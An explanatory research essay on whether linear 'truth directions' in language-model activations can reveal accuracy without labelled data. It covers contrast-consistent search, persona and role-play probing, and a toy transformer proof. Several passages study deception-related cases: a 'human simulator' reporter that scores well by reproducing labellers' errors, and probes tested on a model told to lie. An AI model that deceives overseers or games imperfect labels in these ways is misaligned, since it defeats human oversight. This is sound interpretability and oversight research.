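# Why linear representations of truth in language models might let accuracy be read without labelled data

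## What it means to read accuracy from a model's activations

A language model is a computer program that estimates how a piece of text will continue. To do this, it turns the text into long lists of numbers called activations. Some researchers have tried to read accuracy from these numbers by looking for a simple measurement that gives one result when the model processes a true sentence and another when the sentence is false. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) argued that researchers could find such a measurement without first collecting sentences already labelled true or false.

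Researchers want methods that don't need settled answers because in some cases nobody has them. Developers usually correct a model by showing it answers that people wrote, or by rewarding answers that people rate highly. As Burns and colleagues pointed out, a model trained to imitate people may reproduce their errors, and a model trained for high ratings may produce errors that the raters cannot detect. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) illustrate this problem with a thought experiment in which an AI system guards a diamond in a vault and chooses its plans by predicting what a camera will show. Some plans leave the camera image looking normal even though the diamond is gone. People can label the simple plans, which they understand completely, but they cannot produce reliable training data for the complicated ones.

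Suppose the developers train a reporting component on the simple plans. Two different components would do equally well in that training. A "direct translator" translates the predictor's information about the diamond into human terms, while a "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the video would conclude. They give the same answers wherever people judge correctly, so the training score cannot distinguish them. Where the labellers make mistakes, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces them.

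Unreliable labels also occur in practice. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) includes a task chosen because models do far better on it than people. Five annotators labelled 100 test examples with perfect consistency but only 60% accuracy, while a method that used no human labels reached 80%, matching the result of training on the correct answers. The experimenters could measure this gap only because they had the correct answers. The general problem remains open. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested methods that use no labels, or labels from easier tasks only, on deliberately difficult data and found none that performed reliably.

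### From text to a reading

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In training, it receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, which is about 0.7 if the model gave that token a probability of one half and about 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred. The penalty doesn't depend on whether the text is true, so if the text contains a falsehood, the model is trained to predict the falsehood.

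A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, which its layers update in turn, drawing on the lists of earlier tokens. An activation is the list for one token at one layer. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the main model that Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) examined in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, has 32 layers and lists of 4,096 numbers. Poulis and colleagues read the activation at the full stop that ends a sentence, because only the last position can have gathered information from all the words before it.

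One can treat those 4,096 numbers as the coordinates of a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A direction is then a fixed vector in the same space, usually written θ. To project an activation h onto it, one multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, which gives a single number, θ·h. A linear probe adds a constant b and squeezes the result into the range between 0 and 1:

p = σ(θ·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

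For example, an activation with three numbers instead of 4,096 might be h = (2, −1, 0.5), and the probe might have weights θ = (0.5, 1, 2) and b = 1. Multiplying the matching entries of h and θ gives 1, −1 and 1. Adding these to b gives 2, so the probe's output p is about 0.88. If the probe is meant to detect truth, it classifies this activation as coming from a true sentence. The probe divides the space of activations with a flat boundary and classifies everything on one side as true. If true and false sentences fall on opposite sides, researchers call θ a truth direction.

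Researchers routinely train probes with labels. They run sentences labelled true or false through the model, record the activations, and adjust θ and b until p is high for the true sentences and low for the false ones. The model does not change. Poulis and colleagues used 1,594 sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France", training on 1,116 and keeping the rest for testing. Activations vary with topic, grammar, length, tone and much else, and the labels specify which one property the probe should detect. They also determine which end of the direction means "true".

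Methods that work without labels usually start from a contrast pair. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, give the model a question such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and read the activation at the answer. This gives a reading for both answers, whichever the model would have chosen. Exactly one answer in each pair is right, and a search can use that fact without labels showing which one. Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), introduced by Burns and colleagues in 2022, looks for a probe that gives the two answers opposite and confident values. Labelled probes are still useful for comparison. Burns and colleagues treat them as a ceiling, because if a linear probe can't sort the activations even when trained on the correct answers, a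 search without those answers is unlikely to succeed.

### Three things "accurate" can mean

Experimenters check a probe by comparing its outputs with the answers in a dataset. This gives a well-defined score, but a sentence can be judged accurate by different standards, and for easy sentences those standards lead to the same judgment.

The strictest standard of accuracy is agreement with the real world. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a test of 817 questions that people are prone to answer wrongly, counts a claim as true only if it describes the literal truth about the real world. "Libras have friendly personalities" doesn't qualify, no matter how many people believe it. Some statements are hard to judge by this standard. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) uses a collection of true and false statements that includes definitions, logical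 inferences, ethical judgements and facts from fiction. The statement that Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor, for example, is true only within a novel.

Because a model learns about the world through text, a second possible standard for accuracy is agreement with what most of the training text says. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) describes the "truth" found in earlier probing work this way, as consistency with the majority of the training examples. The two standards differ wherever a mistake is popular. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin and colleagues coined the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that the training text makes likely. They asked versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest version answered that you smash a mirror, which is true but uninformative, and the largest answered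 that you get seven years of bad luck. *TruthfulQA* measures what models write, though, and reading accuracy from activations depends on the possibility that a model that writes a popular falsehood might still carry a better signal in its activations.

Plausibility is related to popularity but distinct from it. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed models obviously true and obviously false claims, labelled as such, then tested them on surprising ones. One example is that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there, which is true but sounds wrong, even though most texts that mention it presumably get it right. During training, the models alternated between judging claims by whether they were true and by whether they sounded true. This experiment too measured answers rather than activations, but the same ambiguity can arise when training a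 probe, because labels on only obvious examples don't distinguish "true" from "sounds true".

Activations might also track what a particular speaker would assert. Tracking Charles Darwin's opinions, including the false ones, helps a model continue a text he wrote. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) wrote statements that are false today but that a historical figure would have endorsed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin. They matched these with false statements on the same topics that the figure would have rejected. Because both sets are false, a gap between their probe readings reflects the speaker. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B to answer in character. The model identified itself as the character in 98% of checks, yet the probe reading for the endorsed falsehoods rose by only 0.05, on a scale where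 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. The gap between the two sets did widen, because the readings for the rejected falsehoods did not keep pace. Training the model to play the role therefore changed its activations, but much less than it changed its answers.

Lampinen and colleagues saw a far larger effect. They replayed two conversations to a model, one in which an AI comes to claim consciousness and one in which an AI ends up describing itself as a god. For questions on the topic of the conversation, the readings inverted, so that wrong answers were read as factual, while readings for general science questions stayed roughly the same. The two studies differ in their models, their topics and how they induce the role, and it is not clear which difference matters. Characters' opinions can also mislead a search that uses no labels. *Challenges with unsupervised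 LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) showed this with an invented character called Alice.

Ying and colleagues tested probes in a case where the truth conflicts with what the listener expects. They told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so that false statements met the request and true ones broke it, and they counted the true ones as lies. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing. With these labels, a probe that tracked only whether statements were true should score near 0, and one that tracked only whether they met the request should score near 1. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements scored about 0.55, which fits neither pattern.

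"Paris is in France" is true, is consistent with nearly all text on the subject, and is something almost any speaker would agree with. A probe that sorts such sentences perfectly must therefore be reading at least one of these properties, but the result doesn't show which.

### The argument in three steps

Collin Burns laid out the reasoning behind the label-free search in 2022, alongside the paper.

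The argument begins with the observation that neural networks tend to learn whatever properties of their input help with their task. Researchers call these properties features. Image models learn to detect edges, and language models learn to detect grammar and sentiment. Burns proposed that truth is also a feature, because a text that has been true so far will probably go on being true, and a model that keeps track of this can predict the continuation better. The rest of the argument works only if the activations contain a quantity, present while the model reads a statement, that varies with accuracy in the sense one cares about. If learning to predict text only teaches the model to track what people commonly say, every later step can succeed and still recover only what people commonly say.

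Burns then considered how networks represent features, many of which appear to be directions. The classic example comes from word vectors, which are lists of numbers that each represent a word: "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen". If truth is also a direction, finding it means choosing one θ and one b rather than searching every possible function of an activation. But the same direction has to work across datasets. If cities and arithmetic had different directions, each would have to be found separately, and a probe found on questions with known answers would not help with questions whose answers are unknown. A network could also represent accuracy non-linearly, in which case even a linear probe trained with labels would fail.

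A linear representation of truth does not by itself remove the need for labels. The direction for truth would be one of many, alongside directions for sentiment, topic and other features, and someone would have to identify it. Burns's answer was that truth has a logical structure which few other features share. If a statement is true, its negation is false, so the probabilities of the two should add up to one. One can therefore look for a direction that satisfies this rule across many contrast pairs. This works only if few other features satisfy the rule in practice, because the search may return any of them instead of truth.

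Burns conceded that other features could follow the same logic as truth, or very nearly, such as "what a person would say is true", and guessed that the models of 2022 might represent only something of that kind. The hope was that there would be few such truth-like features, so that a little extra information could pick out the right one. The logical step therefore has trouble where the meanings of "accurate" diverge, because negation can distinguish truth from topic or tone, but not from what most people believe or what a consistent speaker would say.

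### Two conditions on the model

Burns and colleagues wrote that reading accuracy from a model's activations requires the model to be capable of evaluating whether an input is true and to actively do so for the given input. They added that it is not clear when either condition holds.

Poulis and colleagues offer some evidence on whether the signal depends on the model's ability. For sentences that place one city in one country, probes trained on labelled data were almost perfect from early layers on. Judging a claim that exactly two of five listed cities are in Germany requires the model to recall several facts and count, and a probe trained on sentences of this kind reached an AUROC of 0.82. For equations with three operations, under a prompt that asked whether the equation was correct, the AUROC was 0.59, not far above chance. The drop could mean that the signal fades as tasks exceed the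 models' ability, but the study did not check whether the models could answer these questions in words. The harder sentences were also longer, and a linear probe at the final token would miss an evaluation that the model stored elsewhere or in another form.

Their comparison of prompts bears on active evaluation. They gave the model the same sentences, first alone and then after the question "Is the following correct?" For simple statements about cities, the probe directions from the two settings were almost at right angles. A probe trained on two-operation equations transferred only weakly to city facts when the sentences stood alone, but reached 0.96 with the question. Replacing the colon at the end of the longer prompt with a full stop gave consistent results, so the final punctuation mark does not explain the difference. The most likely explanation is that the question makes the model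 compute something it otherwise computes differently or not at all.

Most of the text a model trains on comes without a request to evaluate whether it is true. If the model does so anyway, the reason must lie in the prediction task itself.

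## Why predicting text rewards keeping track of accuracy

Training on text prediction can lead a model to track a feature of a text's opening whenever that feature carries information about the rest. For example, a film review that opens with complaints will probably go on complaining, so a model that registers the tone of the opening can give more probability to "dull" and less to "delightful". This lowers the prediction penalty, so the model can learn to track sentiment without labels for tone.

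Burns's argument about truth has the same form. If every statement in a passage so far agrees with what a model has learned from other texts, the writer is probably reliable. When the next sentence begins "The capital of Australia is", the model should therefore put nearly all its probability on "Canberra". If the passage has already placed Toronto in Brazil, the model should leave more probability for other cities. One error can also make another specific error more likely. In an example from Ravfogel and colleagues, a text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat.

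Keeping track of accuracy helps a model predict text only if the model has learned enough to recognise some errors and errors tend to occur together. Ravfogel and colleagues call the second condition the truth co-occurrence hypothesis. It holds that, in ordinary text, true statements appear near other true statements, and false statements near other false ones, more often than they would by chance.

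### How much a model can gain

Ravfogel and colleagues calculate the gain in a simplified world. Each text contains two statements, each a subject followed by an attribute, in the order x, y, x′, y′. For example, x might be "the capital city of France" and y "Paris". Every subject has one correct attribute, written g(x). Before producing a text, the generator draws a hidden bit T, which is true with probability ρ. If T is true, both attributes are correct; otherwise, the generator picks both at random from |A| possibilities.

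Consider a model that has memorised all the correct attributes and now has to predict y′. If it ignores T, the best it can do is give the correct attribute the probability α = ρ + (1 − ρ)/|A| and each wrong attribute the probability β = (1 − ρ)/|A|. (The extra term in α is there because a random pick is occasionally correct.) Its average penalty is then

−α log₂ α − (|A| − 1) β log₂ β.

A model with access to T has zero penalty on true texts, where it can predict y′ with certainty. On false texts, all |A| attributes are equally likely, so its penalty is log₂ |A|. Its average penalty is therefore (1 − ρ) log₂ |A|.

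Now let the number of possible attributes grow. The first model's α approaches ρ, and its total probability on wrong attributes approaches 1 − ρ. Its penalty approaches −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) + (1 − ρ) log₂ |A|. The last term is exactly what the second model pays, so the difference between the two is

H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ).

This is the binary entropy of ρ, the uncertainty about a yes-or-no outcome with probability ρ. It is measured in bits if the logarithms are base 2, and one bit is about 0.69 on the natural-logarithm scale. The result makes sense because, with many possible attributes, a random one is almost never correct, so y′ reveals T. A model that ignored T therefore has a higher loss on y′ than a model that had already inferred T.

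| ρ | Average saving (bits) | Saving on a true text | Saving on a false text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.15 | 3.3 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.014 | 6.6 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | no false texts |

When most texts are accurate, most of the reduction in prediction loss from knowing T comes from the few that are not. At ρ = 0.99, a model that ignores T gives the correct attribute a high probability in every text, so it has a high loss on the one text in a hundred that is inaccurate. Knowing T helps mainly by letting the model rely less on what it has memorised when a text is inaccurate.

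The model has to infer T from the text, but the first statement makes this easy. Ravfogel and colleagues' main experiments use 512 possible attributes. With that many and ρ = 0.99, a correct first attribute raises the probability that the text is true from 0.99 to about 0.99998, and an incorrect one lowers it to zero. Knowing T helps less when there are few possible answers. With only two and ρ = 0.5, it saves 0.31 bits instead of 1, because a random pick is right half the time.

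In this calculation, tracking accuracy improves a model's predictions only if some texts are inaccurate. If every text were accurate, the model could predict the memorised attribute each time without checking whether the text was accurate. Ravfogel and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on such sequences. When they trained all the parameters, the activations came to separate true from false texts even at ρ = 0.999, where the gain is about 0.01 bits, but not at ρ = 1.

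The incentive also requires errors to cluster within a text. If the generator drew a fresh bit for each statement instead of one for the whole text, the first statement would carry no information about the second, and the gain would be zero for every value of ρ. The incentive therefore depends on how strongly errors cluster in the text that models actually learn from.

### Whether errors cluster in real text

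Ravfogel and colleagues looked for clustering in MAVEN-FACT, a collection of documents in which each mention of an event is labelled for whether the event happened. They kept 71,274 mentions with a definite label, from 2,913 articles, and sorted them into "certain-true" and "certain-false". About 2.09% were certain-false. If mentions were certain-false independently of each other, two from the same article would both be certain-false with probability 0.00044, but the observed figure was 0.0009, about twice as high. The share of certain-false mentions also varied between articles 23% more than independence would predict.

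These numbers don't support the hypothesis, because "certain-false" doesn't mean that the text made a false claim. *MAVEN-FACT* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024) defines the underlying label as an event that is certain not to happen or have happened. Annotators were asked to judge from the provided text alone. In one example, a driver applied the brakes and reversed the engine but could not stop in time. The event "stop" gets the negative label, although the sentence may be accurate. A sentence that wrongly reported a battle would get the positive label, because according to the text the battle took place.

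So Ravfogel and colleagues counted events that did not happen. These unsurprisingly cluster, since an article about a failed expedition will mention several things that the expedition did not do. The labels can't show whether false claims cluster too. The documents are also poorly suited to answering that question. Ravfogel and colleagues describe them as news articles, but Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *MAVEN*, took them from Wikipedia, where many editors work on the same pages and differences between reliable and unreliable writers are probably small.

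Even taken at face value, the effect is weak. The reported rates imply that the label of one mention gives about 0.0003 bits of information about the label of another in the same article. If every article were entirely true or entirely false, as in the simplified world, the figure would be about 0.15 bits, some five hundred times more. The evidence from individual mentions can add up over the roughly 24 labelled mentions in an article, and the open web surely contains sharper contrasts than Wikipedia does. A site devoted to conspiracy theories, for example, may well make many false claims on one page. But measuring this would require statements checked against the world and grouped by document or author, which the MAVEN-FACT count does not provide.

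The small gain from tracking accuracy also has to compete with everything else that improves prediction. Wen and colleagues observed models switching between truth and plausibility while their training loss and ordinary test results looked stable, so average loss hardly reflected which of the two a model was using. Their explanation is that general mechanisms and shallow ones learned early compete for a model's limited capacity, and that the latest stretch of training data may decide which wins. If so, an incentive to track accuracy can exist without reliably producing a model that does so.

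### What false sentences do to predictions

If training text does contain this clustering, a trained model should predict differently after reading false statements. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on Meta's openly available Llama-3-8B, using simple sentences about which language a person speaks. They placed several true or false sentences before a new sentence and recorded the probability that the model gave to the correct final word. This probability was 4.55 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones, which corresponds to a negative log-probability 1.52 higher.

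They then changed the activations directly. They took the average activation for true sentences, subtracted the average for false ones, and added three times the difference to the model's activations at layer 11. This tended to raise the probability of the correct word, even after false sentences. The direction that separates true from false sentences therefore seems to affect what the model predicts. (Burns and colleagues had also used misleading prompts, though for a different purpose, to see whether their search held up when a model's answers got worse.)

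The drop fits the hypothesis, but language models also tend to repeat what they have just read. Liu and Chu (2026) measured this tendency in 26 models in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*. In their example, the context "Paris is part of France" comes before a question about which country Tokyo is in. This context makes the sentence about Paris a more probable answer and the correct sentence about Japan a less probable one. A correct answer can therefore lose probability even when the context is true.

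Ravfogel and colleagues compared false sentences with true ones, and both kinds name languages, so repetition is not an obvious explanation for the gap they found. It could still explain part of the gap if the true sentences happened to name the right language for the final person more often. Matching the two sets for the languages they mention would rule this out.

Other experiments with wrong answers in the context have had mixed results. *Pigeonholing* (2026) tested seven openly available models on multiple-choice questions after showing them mistaken answers. When the models answered wrongly, they often chose the wrong option they had just seen, which looks like copying. They also became more confident after seeing answers in the context, whether right or wrong. In Ravfogel and colleagues' simplified world, by contrast, false attributes are random, so a false context should make a model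 less confident.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports a result that is harder to explain by copying. The experimenters inserted errors into a model's record of its own earlier turns in a long task. The more errors they inserted, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, beyond what the length of the context explained, and larger models were no less affected. Liu and Chu found that the tendency to repeat the context weakens as models grow. If repetition caused both effects, we would expect both to weaken in larger models. The tasks are too different for this to be decisive, but it suggests that models pick up something about the quality of the preceding text.

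Llama-3-8B may be tracking something narrower than accuracy in general. Wen and colleagues showed models a few film reviews with the labels swapped, so that praise was marked "negative". Larger models often followed the swapped labels on the next review, although this ability appeared and disappeared during training. Llama-3-8B could be doing something similar with the languages. After two wrong answers in a fixed format, it may infer that this particular list contains wrong answers, without forming an estimate of accuracy that would carry over to another subject. The test used only one kind of fact, so its results fit both explanations.

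### Truthful and untruthful speakers

*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) attributes the tendency of accurate statements to appear together to who writes them. Text comes from many sources, which Joshi and colleagues call agents, and no agent is right about everything. To form a general notion of truth, a model would have to group agents that are reliable in different fields, using features they share, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. Joshi and colleagues call what such a group has in common a persona. Once a model has placed a writer in the truthful group, it can predict accurate statements from that writer even on subjects where its training data included nothing by them.

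They looked for signs of this in Alpaca, a model trained to follow instructions, using the *TruthfulQA* questions. A linear probe on the activations after the question, but before any answer, could predict whether Alpaca was about to answer truthfully. Its F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was about 65%, modestly better than chance. The score rose as the model processed more of the question, and it beat chance in all but one of the six largest topic categories, so topic alone doesn't explain it. The probe may still be detecting something other than a persona, such as wording that invites a wrong answer, since many *TruthfulQA* questions presuppose something false. Predicting whether the model will answer truthfully also differs from reading whether a given statement is true.

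In a more striking experiment, Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca on truthful answers to 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest, which concerned unrelated facts. According to an automated judge, the share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%, while training on untruthful answers lowered it to 10%. Training on ordinary quiz questions or web searches gave no improvement, so practice at answering questions doesn't explain the gain. A persona that governs truthfulness across topics would explain the pattern, since the extra training would only need to strengthen or weaken it. But Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that "no" is often the right answer in *TruthfulQA*, and a model could gain a good deal by learning to contradict the question. On a separate set of 83 misconceptions, truthful training raised the score from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. The effect of untruthful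 training did carry over to this set, lowering the score to 31%.

Joshi and colleagues tested whether the structure of the training text is the cause by training small transformers from scratch on arithmetic data they controlled. Each equation began with the name of an agent, and each operator had two interpretations, one of which counted as true. In one version of the data, two agents used the true interpretation at least 80% of the time for every operator, and the other two used it at most 20% of the time. In the other version, all four agents were truthful about some operators, but about different ones, so there was no group of reliable agents. Joshi and colleagues trained probes on half the operators to predict whether the model would answer truthfully, and tested them on the other half. The probes did better when the data contained a truthful group.

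The models' answers differed in the same way. When there was a truthful group, the model predicted truthful answers on a fourth operator for a new agent that had been truthful on three others, though it had never seen that agent's answers on the fourth. Without such a group, the model predicted untruthful answers for the most truthful new agent, because the most similar agent in training had been wrong about that operator.

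This is good evidence that a model can learn to group speakers and apply the grouping to new material. It is weaker evidence about truth, because Joshi and colleagues chose at random which interpretation of each operator to call true. Swapping the names "true" and "false" would give the same kind of training data. The model learned which agents agree with one another, but the label "truthful" came from the experimenters.

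In the arithmetic experiment, a model can tell an agent's group from its name. Ravfogel and colleagues' sequences contain no such cue, so a model can only detect that a text is unreliable by checking its statements against remembered facts. Real text offers both kinds of evidence, and a measure of style may be enough to judge the reliability of much of it. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) builds on the idea of personas to propose that probes aimed at persona states may carry over between datasets better than probes trained on the full activations.

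### When the errors are consistent

The entropy calculation also doesn't depend on which side is true. Suppose false texts always give each subject the same wrong attribute instead of a random one. A model that tracks T can then predict y′ perfectly in both kinds of text, while a model that ignores T has to split its probability between two answers and incurs an expected loss of exactly H₂(ρ). Tracking T reduces the loss by as much as before, but the reduction comes from telling two bodies of text apart. At ρ = 0.5 the two are interchangeable, and the prediction task doesn't identify which one is true.

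Training might still favour correct answers for some other reason, such as their being consistent with one another. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training transformers from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. In some corpora the errors were random, such as simplifying 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 11. In others, the errors in all problems of a given type followed the same false rule, such as expanding a(b + c) to ab + c.

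The way one scores such a model makes a large difference. Suppose it gives the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and divides the other 0.5 equally among ten possible errors. It has no overall preference for being right, yet the correct solution beats each individual error by 0.5 to 0.05. Krestnikov therefore compared the correct solution with all the errors that the generator could have produced:

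share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(error) over all possible errors).

A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would score 50%. With random errors, a model with 86 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) scored 59.0%, and 59.4% on a second corpus. In the usual comparison with a single error, the correct solution won 87.4% of the time, which greatly overstates the preference. Smaller models showed no preference on the main corpus, but they also spread probability over errors that never occurred in training, which could have hidden a slight preference. Models with a newer design and between 418 million and 3.08 billion parameters scored between about 54% and 57%.

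Models of every size failed to favour the correct answer over the main consistent false rules. The smaller models favoured it in 43.5% to 48.8% of comparisons, where the false solutions tended to be slightly shorter and so slightly more probable, and the larger ones stayed within a percentage point of 50%. The same held for Wikipedia paragraphs in which Krestnikov replaced every "France" with "Japan" and every "Paris" with "Tokyo". Frequency had a large effect. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the smallest model favoured the false solution in 72% of comparisons.

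The result was different for one consistent rule, which added a fixed number to the first multiplication and left the rest of the working correct. With this rule, the correct answer held 55.6% at 86 million parameters. Krestnikov has no explanation for this backed by measurements. An earlier version of the work proposed that models prefer the truth because it takes less information to describe, but Krestnikov withdrew that claim after the experiments meant to show it failed their controls.

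Predictability does seem to matter. In a further test, the last digit of a number in the problem determined which of ten possible offsets produced each wrong answer in the training text, a pattern that the models could learn. The correct answer's share fell to between 43% and 45%, perhaps because the models became less sure of it and spread the difference over other errors, rather than because they preferred the false system. When Krestnikov compared the correct answer with only the wrong answer that the pattern picked out, the correct one still held about 65% in a model with 474 million parameters.

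Krestnikov describes no grouping of correct solutions with other correct solutions, so a model in these experiments would have had little to gain from estimating how accurate a text had been so far. The experiments therefore test whether training on contradictory text favours the correct answer for reasons other than clustering. Training favoured it modestly when the errors were scattered but, with the one exception, not when they formed a consistent system. In these settings, the training objective would not correct a popular and coherent falsehood. The models were also far smaller than the ones people use.

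Krestnikov measured probabilities and written answers, not activations. A share of 50% is compatible with activations that separate the two systems cleanly, since a model that gives each answer half its probability must be able to produce both. Joshi and colleagues found something like this in their arithmetic models. Just before the answer, linear probes could recover both the truthful and the untruthful result much better than the result of an unrelated operation, whichever kind of agent was speaking. Conversely, a share of 59% doesn't imply that there is a truth direction, because a model could favour correct solutions problem by problem without computing a common signal. To compute one, the network has to compare the attribute it reads with the one it would have predicted, and record a mismatch in the same form for different facts.

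## How a small transformer comes to separate true from false

Ravfogel and colleagues built a transformer small enough that we can follow this comparison by hand. It has one layer and reads the four-token texts from the entropy calculation: a subject x, an attribute y, a second subject x′ and a second attribute y′. If the subjects are countries and the attributes are capitals, one true text is "France, Paris, Japan, Tokyo". A false text might begin "France, Rome, Japan", after which every capital is equally likely.

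### How the layer compares two attributes

In the simplest version of the model, each token has two coordinates of its own. For "Paris", one marks it as a token in the input, and the other holds its score as a candidate for the next token. Three more coordinates mark the positions in the text. With N facts there are 2N tokens, so each vector has 4N + 3 coordinates, or 83 for 20 facts. The vector e(x) has a 1 on the input coordinate of x and 0 everywhere else, u(y) has a 1 on the output coordinate of y and 0 everywhere else, and p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the vectors for the positions.

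The layer uses attention, the step by which a transformer moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. At each position, it averages contributions from all the tokens so far and adds the average to the current vector. A full transformer learns how much weight to give each earlier token, but here all the weights are equal. The model learns only a matrix W, which turns each token's vector into its contribution. After training, W has a regular pattern, which Ravfogel and colleagues idealise as

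W e(x) = −α₁ e(x) + β₁ u(g(x))

W e(y) = α₂ e(g⁻¹(y)) − β₂ u(y).

All four coefficients are positive, g(x) is the correct attribute of x as before, and g⁻¹(y) is the subject that y belongs to. The term β₁ u(g(x)) is the recalled fact, through which "France" raises the score of "Paris". An attribute lowers its own score, so "Rome" in the text makes "Rome" less likely to come next. The other two terms act on the input coordinates. "France" subtracts from its own coordinate, and "Rome" adds to the coordinate of "Italy".

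A position that receives both contributions contains their sum:

ζ(x, y) = −α₁ e(x) + α₂ e(g⁻¹(y)) + β₁ u(g(x)) − β₂ u(y).

If all the coefficients are 1, the sum for "France, Paris" is −e(France) + e(France) + u(Paris) − u(Paris), which is zero. For "France, Rome", it is −e(France) + e(Italy) + u(Paris) − u(Rome). This vector has four entries of 1 or −1, so its squared length is 4. With other coefficients, the terms for a true pair may not cancel completely, but the squared length is always smaller than for a false pair, by 2α₁α₂ + 2β₁β₂.

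The difference in length is the same for every fact, but a mismatch about France and one about Japan show up on different coordinates. A linear probe can't measure length, because that requires squaring the coordinates and the probe only computes a weighted sum of them.

### Why the model needs normalisation

Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, without a normalisation step in this model, no linear probe can separate true from false at the attribute token. The proof compares four statements: "France, Paris" and "Italy, Rome", which are true, and "France, Rome" and "Italy, Paris", which are false. Each activation is the sum of a part that depends on the country and a part that depends on the city, so the two true activations add up to the same vector as the two false ones. Whatever the coefficients, a probe's weighted sums therefore have the same total for the true pair as for the false pair,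 so they can't be above the threshold for both true statements and below it for both false ones.

Normalisation removes the obstacle. Transformers routinely rescale their activations to a standard size, and the small model does this by dividing each vector v by its length ‖v‖. If the contributions from the position markers cancel, the vector at the attribute token before this step is

v = e(y) + p₂ + ½ ζ(x, y),

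with the factor of one half because attention averages over two tokens. With all coefficients equal to 1, the squared length of v is 2 for a true statement and 2 + 4/4 = 3 for a false one. The coordinate that marks the second position equals 1 in both cases. After the division, it is 1/√2, or about 0.71, for a true statement and 1/√3, or about 0.58, for a false one. A threshold of 0.64 on this single coordinate separates all the true statements from all the false ones.

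The truth direction in this model is thus the direction that marks the second position in the text. Before normalisation, the coordinate along this direction carries no information about truth. Normalisation rescales it according to how much else is in the vector. A false statement leaves more in the vector than a true one, so the coordinate differs between them after normalisation.

The margin is the distance from the threshold to the nearest activation, which here is half the gap between the two values, or about 0.065. For α₁ = α₂ = α and β₁ = β₂ = β, Ravfogel and colleagues print the formula

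δ = (1/(2√2)) · (1 − 1/√(1 + α² + β²)),

which gives 0.149 when both coefficients are 1. The discrepancy comes from the proof, which drops the factor of one half in front of ζ when it computes the lengths. With that factor restored, the formula becomes

δ = (1/(2√2)) · (1 − 1/√(1 + (α² + β²)/4)),

which gives 0.065. The mistake affects the size of the margin, but the separation itself still holds.

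### How the comparison changes the next prediction

The model uses the comparison when it reaches the second subject, where the average runs over three tokens and "Japan" contributes its own recalled fact. If we leave out the contributions from the position markers and keep the coefficients at 1, the vector after a true statement is ⅔ e(Japan) + p₃ + ⅓ u(Tokyo), with a squared length of 14/9. After a false statement, the vector also contains ⅓ ζ, which raises the squared length to 2. Dividing by the length gives "Tokyo" a score of 0.27 after a true statement and 0.24 after a false one.

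The false statement also leaves an entry for "Paris", because nothing cancelled the attribute recalled for "France", so "Paris" gets the same score as "Tokyo". Ravfogel and colleagues prove that this tie occurs for any positive coefficients in the pattern, while after a true statement the correct attribute has a clear lead. With 20 facts and the scaling used in their experiments, the scores above give "Tokyo" a probability of 23% after a true statement and 16% after a false one. The contrast is sharper in the trained model, where the distribution has one tall spike after a true statement but is flatter after a false one, with small spikes on the two recalled attributes.

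The lower confidence improves predictions on the training data. The best prediction after a false statement would give every capital the same probability, but the circuit only partly achieves this because it still gives higher probabilities to the two capitals it has recalled.

### How training builds the circuit

Ravfogel and colleagues also prove that a few large training steps are enough to produce the pattern in W, with errors that shrink as the number of facts grows. The proof uses a simplified model without position markers, trained for two steps on predicting the first attribute and one step on predicting the second.

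The first step creates the recall term, because raising the score of "Paris" after "France" directly improves the prediction. In the second step, "France" comes to subtract its own input coordinate. The model divides by the length of the vector, so shrinking everything else in the vector also raises the final score of "Paris". The third step improves the prediction after "Japan", where leftovers from "France" still add length to the vector and raise the score of "Paris" when the answer should be "Tokyo". Since "Paris" always follows "France" in a true text, training can use the contribution from "Paris" to cancel these leftovers. In a simulated run with 20 facts, the recall term also came first, and the term that adds to the subject's input coordinate came last.

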